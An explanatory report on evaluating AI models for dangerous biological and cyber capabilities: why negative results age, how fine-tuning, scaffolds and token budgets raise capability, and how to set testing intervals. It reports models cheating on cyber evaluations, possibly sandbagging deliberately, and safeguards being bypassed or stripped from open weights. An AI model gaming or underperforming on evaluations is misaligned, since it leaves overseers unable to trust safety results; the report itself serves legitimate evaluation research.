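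Time horizons are also harder to define for laboratory work. An expert working on a cyber task spends most of the time thinking and typing, both of which a model can do. A biological project also involves waiting for cells to grow, obtaining materials and repeating failed experiments. Suppose that breeding a new variety of tomato takes three months of design and nine months of growing and testing. A model whose time horizon on design tasks had doubled many times might do all the design in an afternoon, but the project would still take about nine months.

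An evaluator could still measure a time horizon for the biology work that people do at a computer. This would require timing specialists on many harmless tasks that take from a few minutes to several weeks. AISI's published biology results instead compare models' scores with an expert average, which shows when models passed the experts but not how much longer a task they can now complete.

Automatic scoring that checks only the final answer may count a shortcut as a success. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore also need to examine how a model reached its answer. Biological tests that adopt the cyber format would need the same checks, and a laboratory would still have to confirm that high-scoring designs work.

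## Why a result for one model does not settle the next

Mouton and colleagues found no measurable benefit from two language models when teams planned a biological attack in the summer of 2023. Their finding still holds for those two models, but it is poor evidence about a model from 2026. The reasoning behind this has four premises:

1. A reassuring result shows only that one model, under one level of elicitation, fell short.
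2. Later models differ from the one that evaluators tested.
3. The tested model can itself improve after release.
4. Evaluators usually don't know how far the model fell short.

If all four are true, a reassuring result becomes weaker evidence as time passes, even when the evaluators made no mistakes.

### What a failed attempt shows

An evaluator needs only one success to show that a model can do a task. To show that the model cannot do it, the evaluator would have to rule out every request, tool and scaffold that someone might try, including those that nobody has invented yet.

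A success can also mislead, because the model may have cheated or seen the answers in training. Barnett and Thiergart also caution that an ability shown in a controlled test may not carry over to real conditions. But evaluators can check for cheating at the time, and after that the finding lasts. Better safeguards may block access to the ability without removing it. A failure, however, may still be revised for as long as anyone can use the model.

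A model's failure on a test is more reassuring when the test has higher *sensitivity*, the chance of detecting a capability that is present. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% probability that a model has some ability, and their test never gives a false alarm. If the model fails, that probability falls to about 17% when the test's sensitivity is 80%, but only to about 38% when it is 40%. If the model passes, the probability rises to 100% in both cases.

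Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list further assumptions behind a reassuring result. Evaluators must have considered every path to harm that an attacker could find. The tasks they test must be necessary for an attacker to cause the harm, since otherwise a model might fail the test and still help. Evaluators must also bring out at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify this last assumption for misuse if they have better access than the public, such as access to a version of the model without trained refusals.

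A common objection is that planning tests matter little because laboratory skill is the real obstacle. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. An attacker would still need to get materials and do the physical work. Mouton and colleagues also expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning.

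The objection is a good reason not to treat a high planning score as proof of danger. But an old planning result still may not hold for newer models, and someone who already has laboratory skills may lack only the plan. The evidence that models give beginners little help in a laboratory comes mainly from one trial with models from mid-2025, so it may also become outdated.

The AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, beginners with a language model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, and frequent users may have succeeded because they were more diligent. Still, the report is a reason to keep testing whether a lack of laboratory skill remains an obstacle.

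### Later models and the possibility of a plateau

A new model usually has different training data and better algorithms, and often more training computation, so evaluators cannot work out its abilities from its predecessor's score. It may do worse on some tasks, as AISI found.

These setbacks offer little protection against misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever available model performs best on the task. The ability that matters is therefore the best that any available model has shown, and it falls only if a developer manages to withdraw that model.

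A given level of ability also becomes more widely available over time. According to the AI Security Institute, the cost of developing a system with that level of ability has historically fallen quickly. In late 2025, the Institute put the gap between closed and open models at four months on an index of general ability and at most eight months on METR's time-horizon tasks. If these gaps hold for the ability being tested, open models may cross a threshold less than a year after a closed model does, and a reassuring result for earlier open models would then not apply to the newest ones.

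Progress could level off. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre for AI and security, acknowledges in a RAND press release (2026) that nobody knows how fast AI abilities in biology will advance. A slowdown would keep old results useful for longer, but they would still become less reliable because people could keep finding better ways to use existing models. Evaluators would also have to keep testing to confirm the slowdown and to check that flat scores did not come from a saturated test. In cyber tasks, where the record is best, AISI has so far underestimated the pace of progress.

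### How the same model improves after release

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so an old score may no longer describe the version in use. An unchanged model can also do better than it did when it was tested.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a particular kind of work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its model gpt-oss before releasing the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. OpenAI wanted to estimate how capable the model could become in biology and cybersecurity if a skilled, well-funded attacker trained it for misuse.

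The trained version of gpt-oss did substantially better than the released version on many biology tests. On one set of long questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the trained version still did worse than the experts. The training made little difference in cybersecurity. In most of OpenAI's own tests, the trained versions scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available from open models, and it released the weights.

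Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Testing only the released version would have missed much of what the model could do. They also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, so even this deliberate search for the worst case may not have found it.

A better scaffold can improve a model without further training. In the AI Security Institute's comparison on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the gap between the best and basic scaffolds was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. Historically, a new model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. Testing only with basic scaffolds would therefore have underestimated the older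 model by more than a generation.

The Institute has since seen signs that the gap is closing, but it cannot tell whether scaffolds have become less important, the test is saturated, or the people who build scaffolds have yet to catch up with the latest models. So the 40% figure is good evidence that a large gap can exist, but a poor estimate of its size today. Scaffolds can also let a model use an existing ability more efficiently. On one set of cyber tasks, the Institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed.

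Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. In 2026, AISI raised these limits and measured how the results changed. The time horizons in the table are for an 80% success rate.

| Test | Lower limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering tasks | 1 million | 10 million | Scores rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Scores rose by about 22% |
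| Cyber time horizon, best current models | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| Cyber time horizon, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 40 minutes to 4 hours |

Suppose a company had to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete eight-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. The best current models would be well below that threshold with the lower limit and well above it with the higher one. A sevenfold increase in the horizon equals 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months of new models at AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling.

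A fixed token limit affects results most on long tasks, which a model may fail only because it runs out of tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long requires about five to ten times as many tokens. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

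Prices also fall, so a run that is too expensive for most attackers this year may be affordable next year, even with the same model and scaffold.

More computing time does not always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten leading models, found that longer runs stopped producing improvements after a point. Making several attempts in parallel also had limited value, because the models could not reliably identify which of their answers were correct. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, though with diminishing gains.

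The kind of work seems to matter more than the number of tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised success on a test of offensive security skills but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one. On the defensive test, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key evidence. Wallace and colleagues found that having a model answer each multiple-choice biology question many times and taking its most frequent answer did not raise its score.

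For cyber tasks, a low score under a tight limit gives little reassurance. The evidence for this is weaker for written biological plans, where a model cannot easily check its own work.

A test result may also no longer apply once a developer connects the model to a web browser or other software. Wallace and colleagues say that browsing had substantially improved scores on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work. Browsing helped gpt-oss much less in cyber challenges, where it found useful information only 4% of the time. OpenAI's 2024 study with 100 participants used GPT-4 without a browser, so its results do not cover GPT-4 with one.

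**Changes outside the model.** Biological design tools are AI systems that work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. RAND's podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions an experiment from earlier that year in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not humans. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* describes language models and design tools as complementary: language models can give technical guidance, while design tools can propose new proteins and predict the effects of genetic changes.

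A language model that cannot do this design work itself may still be able to operate the software that does, or explain that software to a user. If the software appeared after the evaluation, the result does not cover the model and software used together, and the old score can become misleading even if the model has not changed.

Changes outside a model can also shrink its uplift, as better web search did in the tomato example. The model then adds less risk, but total risk may still rise.

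### Why later tests cannot undo a release

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can respond to a worse result in a later test by tightening the filters, limiting what users may do or withdrawing the model. It can also monitor how people use the model. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

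None of this works once a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version. The AI Security Institute points out that developers cannot repair weaknesses in these copies, and that users can switch off any additional filters. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove, and that their abilities were comparable to those of the best models.

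A reassuring test result before an open release must remain valid for as long as people might use the model, even as scaffolds improve and computing becomes cheaper. Few developers come close to testing for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches for open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

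There are still strong arguments for releasing weights. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that open models strengthen defences and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. For example, CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had blocked some of the work. The difficulty of recalling released weights is a reason for more demanding tests before a release, but it does not by itself determine whether the release is justified.

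Tests after a release are still worthwhile, because people can strengthen other defences in response to the results. RAND recommends nine such defences, including better screening of customers who order biological materials and faster responses to outbreaks, but warns that some will take years to build. If a bad result arrives after the weights are public, there may be too little time to put them in place.

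### The unmeasured distance

Evaluators could rely on a result for longer if they knew that the model was far below the threshold. A pass or fail does not show how far below it is, and Mouton and colleagues did not measure that distance either.

A score of zero is especially uninformative. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. A model that needs one hint is presumably closer to success than one that needs ten, but both score zero without hints.

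Developers often test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the time between tests, so a model gains both before anyone tests it again. The two may also appear together, for instance because the same improvement in training produces both. More frequent tests would then reveal the danger sooner but give no advance warning.

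In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no reliable way to predict the size of this gap, or even whether there is one. A good record of past predictions would help, but there may be few generations of models to build one from. The forecasts made since the paper appeared in 2024, including AISI's on cyber tasks, hardly amount to such a record.

The reassurance from a model failing a test fades over time. In the earlier example of test sensitivity, there was a 17% probability that the best available model had the ability even though it had failed the test. Suppose that if the ability is missing, there is a 20% chance in each six-month period that a new model or an improvement to an old one will supply it. The probability rises to 33% after six months and 47% after a year. Just under 14 months after the test, it returns to 50%, where it was before the test.

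The numbers are invented, and a constant 20% is unrealistic. The chance in the first six months would be much higher for a model that had nearly passed than for one that was far from passing, so how far a model was from passing matters as well as whether it passed.

### When a result carries over to another model

Evaluators don't have to test every model from scratch. If a capable model has fallen short of a threshold in a thorough test, a weaker model probably falls short too. Evaluators can therefore run only a few quick tests on a smaller version of a model they have already examined closely.

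OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss relied partly on this kind of inference. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the worst-case version of gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, so gpt-oss was probably below High as well. Wallace and colleagues made the comparison deliberately cautious by giving gpt-oss an advantage. They tested it after training for maximum capability, while the version of o3 they used did not refuse requests but had no such training.

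The inference depends on several assumptions. One is that the stronger model's result is sound, since any mistake in it carries over to the conclusion about the weaker model. If OpenAI's tests had underestimated o3, the conclusion about gpt-oss would also have been too reassuring. OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as High that same summer, so its models were evidently close to the threshold, and even a small error could have mattered.

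The second model must also be weaker at the relevant tasks, and a lower average score is not enough to show this. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and about the same as o3 across four tests from SecureBio. Some of the tests had margins of error of several points, so small differences in either direction mean little.

Finally, a stronger model's result covers a weaker model only if people can't do more with the weaker model than evaluators did with the stronger one. A result for a hosted model with monitored access does not automatically cover a less capable model whose weights anyone can modify. OpenAI dealt with this by fine-tuning gpt-oss before the comparison.

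Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide a large change over time. Suppose a company accepts any new open-weight model that scores no more than three points above the best existing one. After five such releases, the best score could be 15 points higher, although each decision looked harmless. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

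A model's failure at a task does not show that a stronger model would also fail. If a model can do a task, evaluators can usually assume that its more capable successor can too, but AISI has found exceptions, so they still have to check when the exact answer matters.

### Whether developers could assume the capability

Because only positive results carry over to later models, developers could assume that every new model has the dangerous capability and stop testing for it. OpenAI already does something similar when it treats each new leading model as High in biology. This saves effort and rules out false negatives at that threshold. It may also restrict scientists unnecessarily if the assumption is wrong, but that risk shrinks as the capability becomes more likely.

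Testing still has to continue after that, because companies' policies contain higher thresholds, such as Anthropic's second one, which concerns novel weapons. A developer that assumed its models had crossed every threshold would have to apply the strictest safeguards to all of them or stop releasing them. In practice, it has to test for the next threshold, and each reassuring result becomes weaker evidence over time, as earlier ones did.

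The safeguards also become more important, because the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability to do harm. The AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. This took 10 minutes of expert effort for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is a considerable improvement, but it applies to biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the Institute found much weaker protection elsewhere.

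A more capable model is not necessarily better protected. In data from a public competition, the AI Security Institute found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Safeguard strength depended mostly on how much work the developer had put in. A safeguard test also covers only the attacks that testers tried, so developers have to repeat it as attackers find new methods and as the model or its filters change.

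## How to calculate a testing interval

A reassuring result becomes weaker evidence as models improve, so evaluators have to decide when to test again. The interval depends on how far the best model was below the threshold, how fast models are improving, how likely the test is to detect the ability, and how much harm the ability could cause before anyone knows about it. The doubling times in the worked examples below come from AISI's cyber tests, and the other inputs are illustrative.

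### The longest safe interval

Suppose that a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete eight-hour tasks, and that the best model's time horizon is one hour. The margin is then three doublings, from one hour to two, four and eight.

The evaluators may have underestimated the model, so they subtract an allowance for weak elicitation. An allowance of one doubling means that the true horizon could already be two hours. They subtract it only once, because weak elicitation mainly lowers the starting point. They also subtract the time that the developer needs to put stronger safeguards in place, since a warning on the day of the crossing would come too late. The longest safe interval is then:

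T = (m − a) × D − s

The testing interval in months is (m − a) × D − s, where m is the margin in doublings, a is the allowance in doublings, D is the doubling time in months, and s is the preparation time in months. If the margin is three doublings, the allowance is one, and preparation takes three months, then a doubling time of eight months gives an interval of 2 × 8 − 3 = 13 months. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 2 × 4.7 − 3 = 6.4 months.

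AISI made both doubling-time estimates within about three months of each other. An evaluator who relied on the slower one would have planned the next test for month 13. If the faster one was correct, a model would have crossed the threshold after 9.4 months, which is 3.6 months before the test and 6.6 months before the safeguards. It is therefore safer to use the shortest credible doubling time, but even a testing interval of 6.4 months may be too long, because the next two models that AISI tested exceeded the faster trend.

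Small changes to the other inputs also matter. The table shows the longest safe interval in months.

| Margin | Allowance | Preparation | Doubling in 8 months | Doubling in 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 1 doubling | 3 months | 13 | 6.4 |
| 3 doublings | 1 doubling | 6 months | 10 | 3.4 |
| 2 doublings | 1 doubling | 3 months | 5 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 doublings | 1 doubling | 3 months | 1 | none |

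"None" means the formula gives a negative number. The developer should then start preparing the safeguards at once, because it no longer has time to wait for another test.

An allowance of one doubling may be too small. In AISI's cyber tests, a higher token limit alone added about 2.8 doublings. Subtracting that much from a margin of three would leave no safe interval at either doubling time. Better elicitation lets evaluators wait longer between tests, because each doubling they remove from the allowance adds one doubling time to the interval.

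Policies for advanced AI models already contain parts of this calculation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, asks for a safety margin that covers both weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is too small.

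*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Google's policy only 10% for how often it requires tests, partly because Google had not explained what the buffer was or what determined the frequency. Publishing the margin, the doubling time and the preparation time would address that criticism and let outsiders check the interval.

The calculation is hardest to apply to biology, where no published test has a scale on which ability doubles at a known rate. For example, a rise from 44% to 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test cannot be converted into doublings. Evaluators could instead estimate how many months remain before a model crosses the threshold, then subtract the preparation time. But experts' forecasts for that test were at least five years too late, so this estimate needs its own large margin for error.

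Progress also comes in jumps. A single release could use up two doublings of margin in one day, and only testing the model before release would detect this in time. The formula therefore gives the longest wait between tests if nothing, such as a new release, calls for one sooner.

### How the sensitivity of a test affects the delay

The *detection lag* is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the test that reveals it. If the test always detects a crossing, and a crossing is equally likely at any point between two tests, the average lag is half the interval. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for equipment failures that only an inspection can reveal.

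Real tests do miss abilities. If each test has a probability p of detecting the ability, and each result is independent of the others, evaluators will need 1/p tests on average. The first comes half an interval after the crossing, and every further test adds a whole interval T:

mean lag = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A test every six months with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a mean lag of 6 × (1.11 − 0.5), or about 3.7 months. A test every three months with a sensitivity of 0.25 has a mean lag of 3 × (4 − 0.5), or 10.5 months. The second schedule tests twice as often but takes almost three times as long, on average, to find the ability.

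| Interval | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.3 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |

The weak test would have to run about once a month to perform as well as the strong test run every six months. That might be practical for automated questions, but hardly for a red-team exercise.

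Some crossings can also go undetected for much longer than the average delay. In the year after a crossing, the strong six-monthly test runs twice and the weak three-monthly test runs four times. The probability that every run misses the crossing is 0.1², or 1%, for the strong test and 0.75⁴, or 32%, for the weak one.

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to set the interval when they have an alert level like Google's. Suppose the alert level is two doublings below the threshold, the doubling time is 4.7 months and preparation takes three months. Evaluators then have 6.4 months to notice that a model has passed the alert level. A single test with a sensitivity of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance of missing the warning, and two tests, one every 3.2 months, reduce this to 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.25, evaluators need eight tests, or one about every 24 days, to reduce the chance to 10%.

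These figures hold only if each test has an independent chance of finding the ability. A test could have a sensitivity of 0.25 because the model succeeds on some days and fails on others, in which case repeating the test helps. It could also have that sensitivity because it covers only one of four equally likely paths to harm. If the model's new ability lies on one of the other three, the test will miss it every time. For tests every three months, the formula gives a mean lag of 10.5 months in both cases, but in the second there is a three-in-four chance that the test would never find the ability.

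If a share b of dangerous abilities lies in such a blind spot, the chance of having missed an ability after n tests is:

b + (1 − b) × (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose b is 20% and the test detects half of the other abilities each time. The chance of a miss is 60% after one test, 40% after two, 25% after four and about 20% after ten. Further repetition barely reduces it.

Repeated evaluations can share blind spots for many reasons. The scaffold may lack a necessary tool each time, or a correct approach may be marked wrong because the marking guide's writers did not consider it. A model that refuses in one test will probably refuse in the next. Chipoyera's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, describes engineering models in which inspections go wrong through human error, faulty instruments or incomplete information. An error caused by an inspector's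 tiredness may not recur, but a faulty instrument will stay faulty until someone replaces it. Changing the questions, the team or the scaffold can therefore reveal more than running the same test again.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the test's sensitivity stays constant. Models usually keep improving after they cross a threshold, so an ability that evaluators barely missed in January may be obvious by July. But the July test still has to cover that ability, and by then people may have been using the model for months.

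### Weighing the cost of tests against the harm of delay

More frequent tests find a crossing sooner but cost more. Engineers face the same tradeoff with equipment that can fail without any visible sign, such as a backup generator. In 1963, Barlow and colleagues published a mathematical model that balances the cost of inspections against the loss from an unnoticed failure. Chipoyera sets out the model in detail.

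For AI models, let c be the cost of one test, λ the average number of threshold crossings per month, and h the harm per month while a crossing remains undetected. Testing every T months costs c/T per month. Each crossing stays undetected for T/2 months on average, so the expected harm is λhT/2 per month. The total is:

cost per month = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero:

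T* = √(2c / (λh))

At that interval, the developer spends exactly as much on tests as it expects to lose through late detection.

The square-root formula is an approximation. In Chipoyera's version of the exact model, with the symbols used here, the best interval T satisfies e^(λT) − λT = 1 + λc/h. When a crossing within one interval is unlikely, e^(λT) is close to 1 + λT + (λT)²/2. Substituting this into the equation gives the square-root formula.

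Suppose a test costs $500,000, a crossing happens once every five years on average, and an undetected crossing causes $10 million of expected harm per month. The best interval is then about 2.4 months. The exact equation gives almost the same answer.

Because the testing interval grows with the square root of a test's cost, a test that costs 100 times as much should be run one-tenth as often, other things being equal. If a $20,000 set of automated questions should be run monthly, a $2 million laboratory trial of equal sensitivity should be run about every ten months. This comparison is rough because the two tests detect different things, but it supports running cheap tests more often than expensive ones.

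Sensitivity affects the result as well. Replacing T/2 with the mean lag for an imperfect test gives:

T* = √(c / (λh × (1/p − 1/2)))

With a sensitivity of 0.25, the best interval in the example falls from 2.4 months to about four weeks. The weaker test also costs much more overall, because it must be run more often and still leaves longer delays. By this formula, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 is worth up to 5.7 times the price of one with a sensitivity of 0.25. The better test would be worth even more if it also had fewer blind spots. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can be wrong and take time to carry out, though it too requires an estimate of how likely failure is at each time.

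The inputs to this calculation are more uncertain for AI models than for generators. An engineer can estimate λ from hundreds of generators that have failed, but AI evaluators have only a few models and thresholds to work from, and they can't tell from precautionary safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, since progress has sped up and each threshold may be easier or harder to reach than the last.

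The harm h is even harder to estimate. It depends on whether anyone would misuse the model before the developer found out, and the outcome could range from no harm to a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's forecasts imply that a model as good as the best virology team adds 0.1 percentage points a month to the risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or at least 100 expected deaths per month. But h should include only the harm that earlier detection could prevent.

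The uncertainty can change the best interval from days to more than a year. If the harm in the example were $1 billion a month instead of $10 million, the best interval would be about a week. If the harm were $1 million a month and a crossing happened only once in 20 years, it would be about 15 months. Because of the square root, a hundredfold error in h changes the interval only tenfold, but a tenfold range is still too wide to set a schedule.

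Inspection theory has methods for handling missing information. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost when the probability of failure is unknown. A simpler method, which Munford and Shahani proposed in 1972, sets inspection times so that the probability of a new failure is the same in every interval. Evaluators could, for example, test whenever the chance of a crossing since the last test reaches 10%. In the earlier example of a fading result, where the chance was 20% per six months, this limit would require a test about every 2.8 months.

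This method still needs an estimate of how likely a crossing is, but it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and can state that policy judgement openly. Developers could supply the estimate. The European Commission's code asks them to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has already reached, and they may give the forecast as a range or a probability distribution.

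The method also adjusts the schedule when the rate changes. Chipoyera explains that the intervals should get shorter over time for equipment that wears out, because it becomes steadily more likely to fail. Evaluators who expect a model to get closer to a threshold with every release have a similar reason to shorten their intervals.

The 1963 model assumes that a problem ends when an inspection finds it. This fits AI poorly, because stronger safeguards may take months to put in place. That delay adds the same amount of harm whatever the testing interval, so it does not change the optimal interval, T*. However, it makes each crossing of a capability threshold more harmful and earlier warning more valuable.

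The other assumption is that checking does no damage. Tests do not harm a language model, but frequent use can damage the test, because its questions may leak and end up in training data. Monthly tests that reuse the same questions may therefore lose sensitivity, even though such frequent testing seems thorough.

### A model of tests at different levels of danger

The calculations so far treat a test's sensitivity as a single number, but a developer may have good tests for abilities that models already have and poor ones for abilities just beyond those. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

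The method places all dangerous abilities on one scale, y, from least to most severe. The best AI system has reached some unknown level, yₜ, and evaluators have tests for different levels. Tests for levels above yₜ always come back negative. Tests for levels at or below yₜ may detect the ability or miss it. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test detects an ability, so it can never be above the true level.

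A sensitivity function, r(y), describes how good the tests are at each level. If r is 0.5 throughout a range one unit long, the tests in that range have about a 39% chance of detecting something. If r is 2, the chance is about 86%. The probability that the evaluators' estimate is no higher than a given level ŷ is the probability that all the tests between ŷ and yₜ miss:

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

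Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and the integral adds up the sensitivity over the whole range. This integral can be large because the tests are good or because the AI system has moved far beyond ŷ.

Bova and colleagues use this distribution to calculate three quantities. The bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true level. The chance of a missed crossing is the probability that no test at or above the threshold detects the ability. The lag is how far the AI system advances past the threshold before a test reveals it.

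In the example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and rises by one unit each period. Two evaluators use tests of constant sensitivity, but one evaluator's tests are four times as sensitive. The expected lag is 0.5 periods with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. Even with the weaker tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 0.1, because they keep providing new opportunities to detect it up to level 10.

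Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 for both evaluators from level 6 onwards, as might happen if nobody had the money to design tests for more severe dangers. The weaker evaluator's chance of missing the crossing rises from just under 0.1 to 0.4. A separate calculation reproduces both figures with an original sensitivity of 0.5:

before the cut: exp(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08

after the cut: exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.41

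The better evaluator still has only about a 10% chance of missing the crossing, because its tests between levels 5 and 6 catch most cases early. If the threshold is above the point where sensitivity drops, both evaluators have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing.

After the cut, the weaker evaluator's expected lag falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 because the average includes only the crossings it detects, and the cut mostly removes the detections with the longest lags. An institute that judged its testing by how quickly it had found past crossings could mistake such a loss of detections for an improvement, since it would have no record of the crossings it missed.

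Putting many tests just above the threshold, as the example suggests, also has a drawback. When Bova and colleagues reverse the pattern, so that most of the testing covers levels above 6, the evaluators eventually detect the crossing but know little about the AI system's progress before then. They may see no sign of danger for a long time and conclude that they can cut their testing budget. If evaluators instead test only near their latest estimate, and that estimate is too low, the new tests will also be too low and the errors will accumulate. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

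In their simulations of testing over time, Bova and colleagues assume that a test which missed an ability in one period will miss it again in the next, so only tests for newly reached levels, or entirely new tests, provide more information. The mean-lag formula instead assumes that each repetition has a new chance of detecting the ability. Real tests probably fall between the two. Repeating an agent task is useful if a model passes it on one attempt in four, but repeating a question set won't reveal abilities in a subject it leaves out. An institute deciding whether to test twice as often should therefore first find out whether repeated runs of its tests give different results. If they don't, the money would be better spent on new tests.

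The paper also gives reasons why sensitivity might fall as models become more dangerous. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, which leaves less time to build difficult tests. Models might deliberately underperform during evaluations. People facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm. In a simulation where funding for new tests falls quickly, the estimates are accurate at first and then become much too low around the threshold, so years of accurate estimates could give false confidence.

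The model depends on strong assumptions, which Bova and colleagues accept are unlikely to hold in practice. It uses a single scale, which cannot represent a system that is excellent at planning but poor at laboratory advice, or a danger that arises only when several abilities combine. It assumes that tests never give false alarms, although an automatic grader may pass a plan that would not work. It also assumes that a system at a given level has every ability below it, but AISI has found that some newer systems do worse than older ones on some tasks. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that it would be difficult to derive sensitivity values from them.

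The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any existing test. The example still shows that the time evaluators take to notice a crossing depends heavily on tests for abilities that no model has yet shown. A developer with a fixed schedule may see those tests as a waste of money until a model passes one.

### Calendar, compute and event triggers

A schedule also needs a rule for when the next test is due. Evaluators can test after a fixed time, after a fixed increase in training computation, or after an event such as a new release.

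Calendar triggers, which start tests on fixed dates, are easy to plan and easy for outsiders to check. They also catch gradual changes that aren't marked by any single event, such as better scaffolds and cheaper computing. Simple rules like this can work well. In structural engineering, *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites research on single components in which inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated probability of failure reached a fixed limit, cost about the same overall as following schedules from much more complex methods. But evaluators know far less about how language models improve than engineers know about how steel corrodes, and a calendar interval based on an old doubling time can quickly become too long.

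**Compute triggers.** Developers can measure a training run's computation and know it in advance, so they can plan a test before the run reaches a given size. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed testing a model during training and shortening the intervals as it approached the performance of the previous best model. He argued that some abilities appear late in training, even when the model's error in predicting text, the usual measure of progress, has fallen steadily. Evenly spaced tests could miss the period in which the model changes most.

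His proposed starting point was 10²² floating-point operations (individual calculations), which is now far too low to identify the most advanced models. EU law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times as many, poses systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU code expect hundreds of models to pass even that level within a few years. Any fixed number will become outdated in the same way, so a rule that refers to the latest leading model will last longer.

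Better algorithms also let developers get more ability from the same computation. *Effective compute* accounts for this by counting an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra computation. In 2023, Hillebrandt estimated that training computation doubled every year and that better algorithms halved the amount needed every nine months. At those rates, a rule that required a test after each fourfold increase would lead to a test every 24 months if it counted only physical computation, or about every ten months if it counted effective compute.

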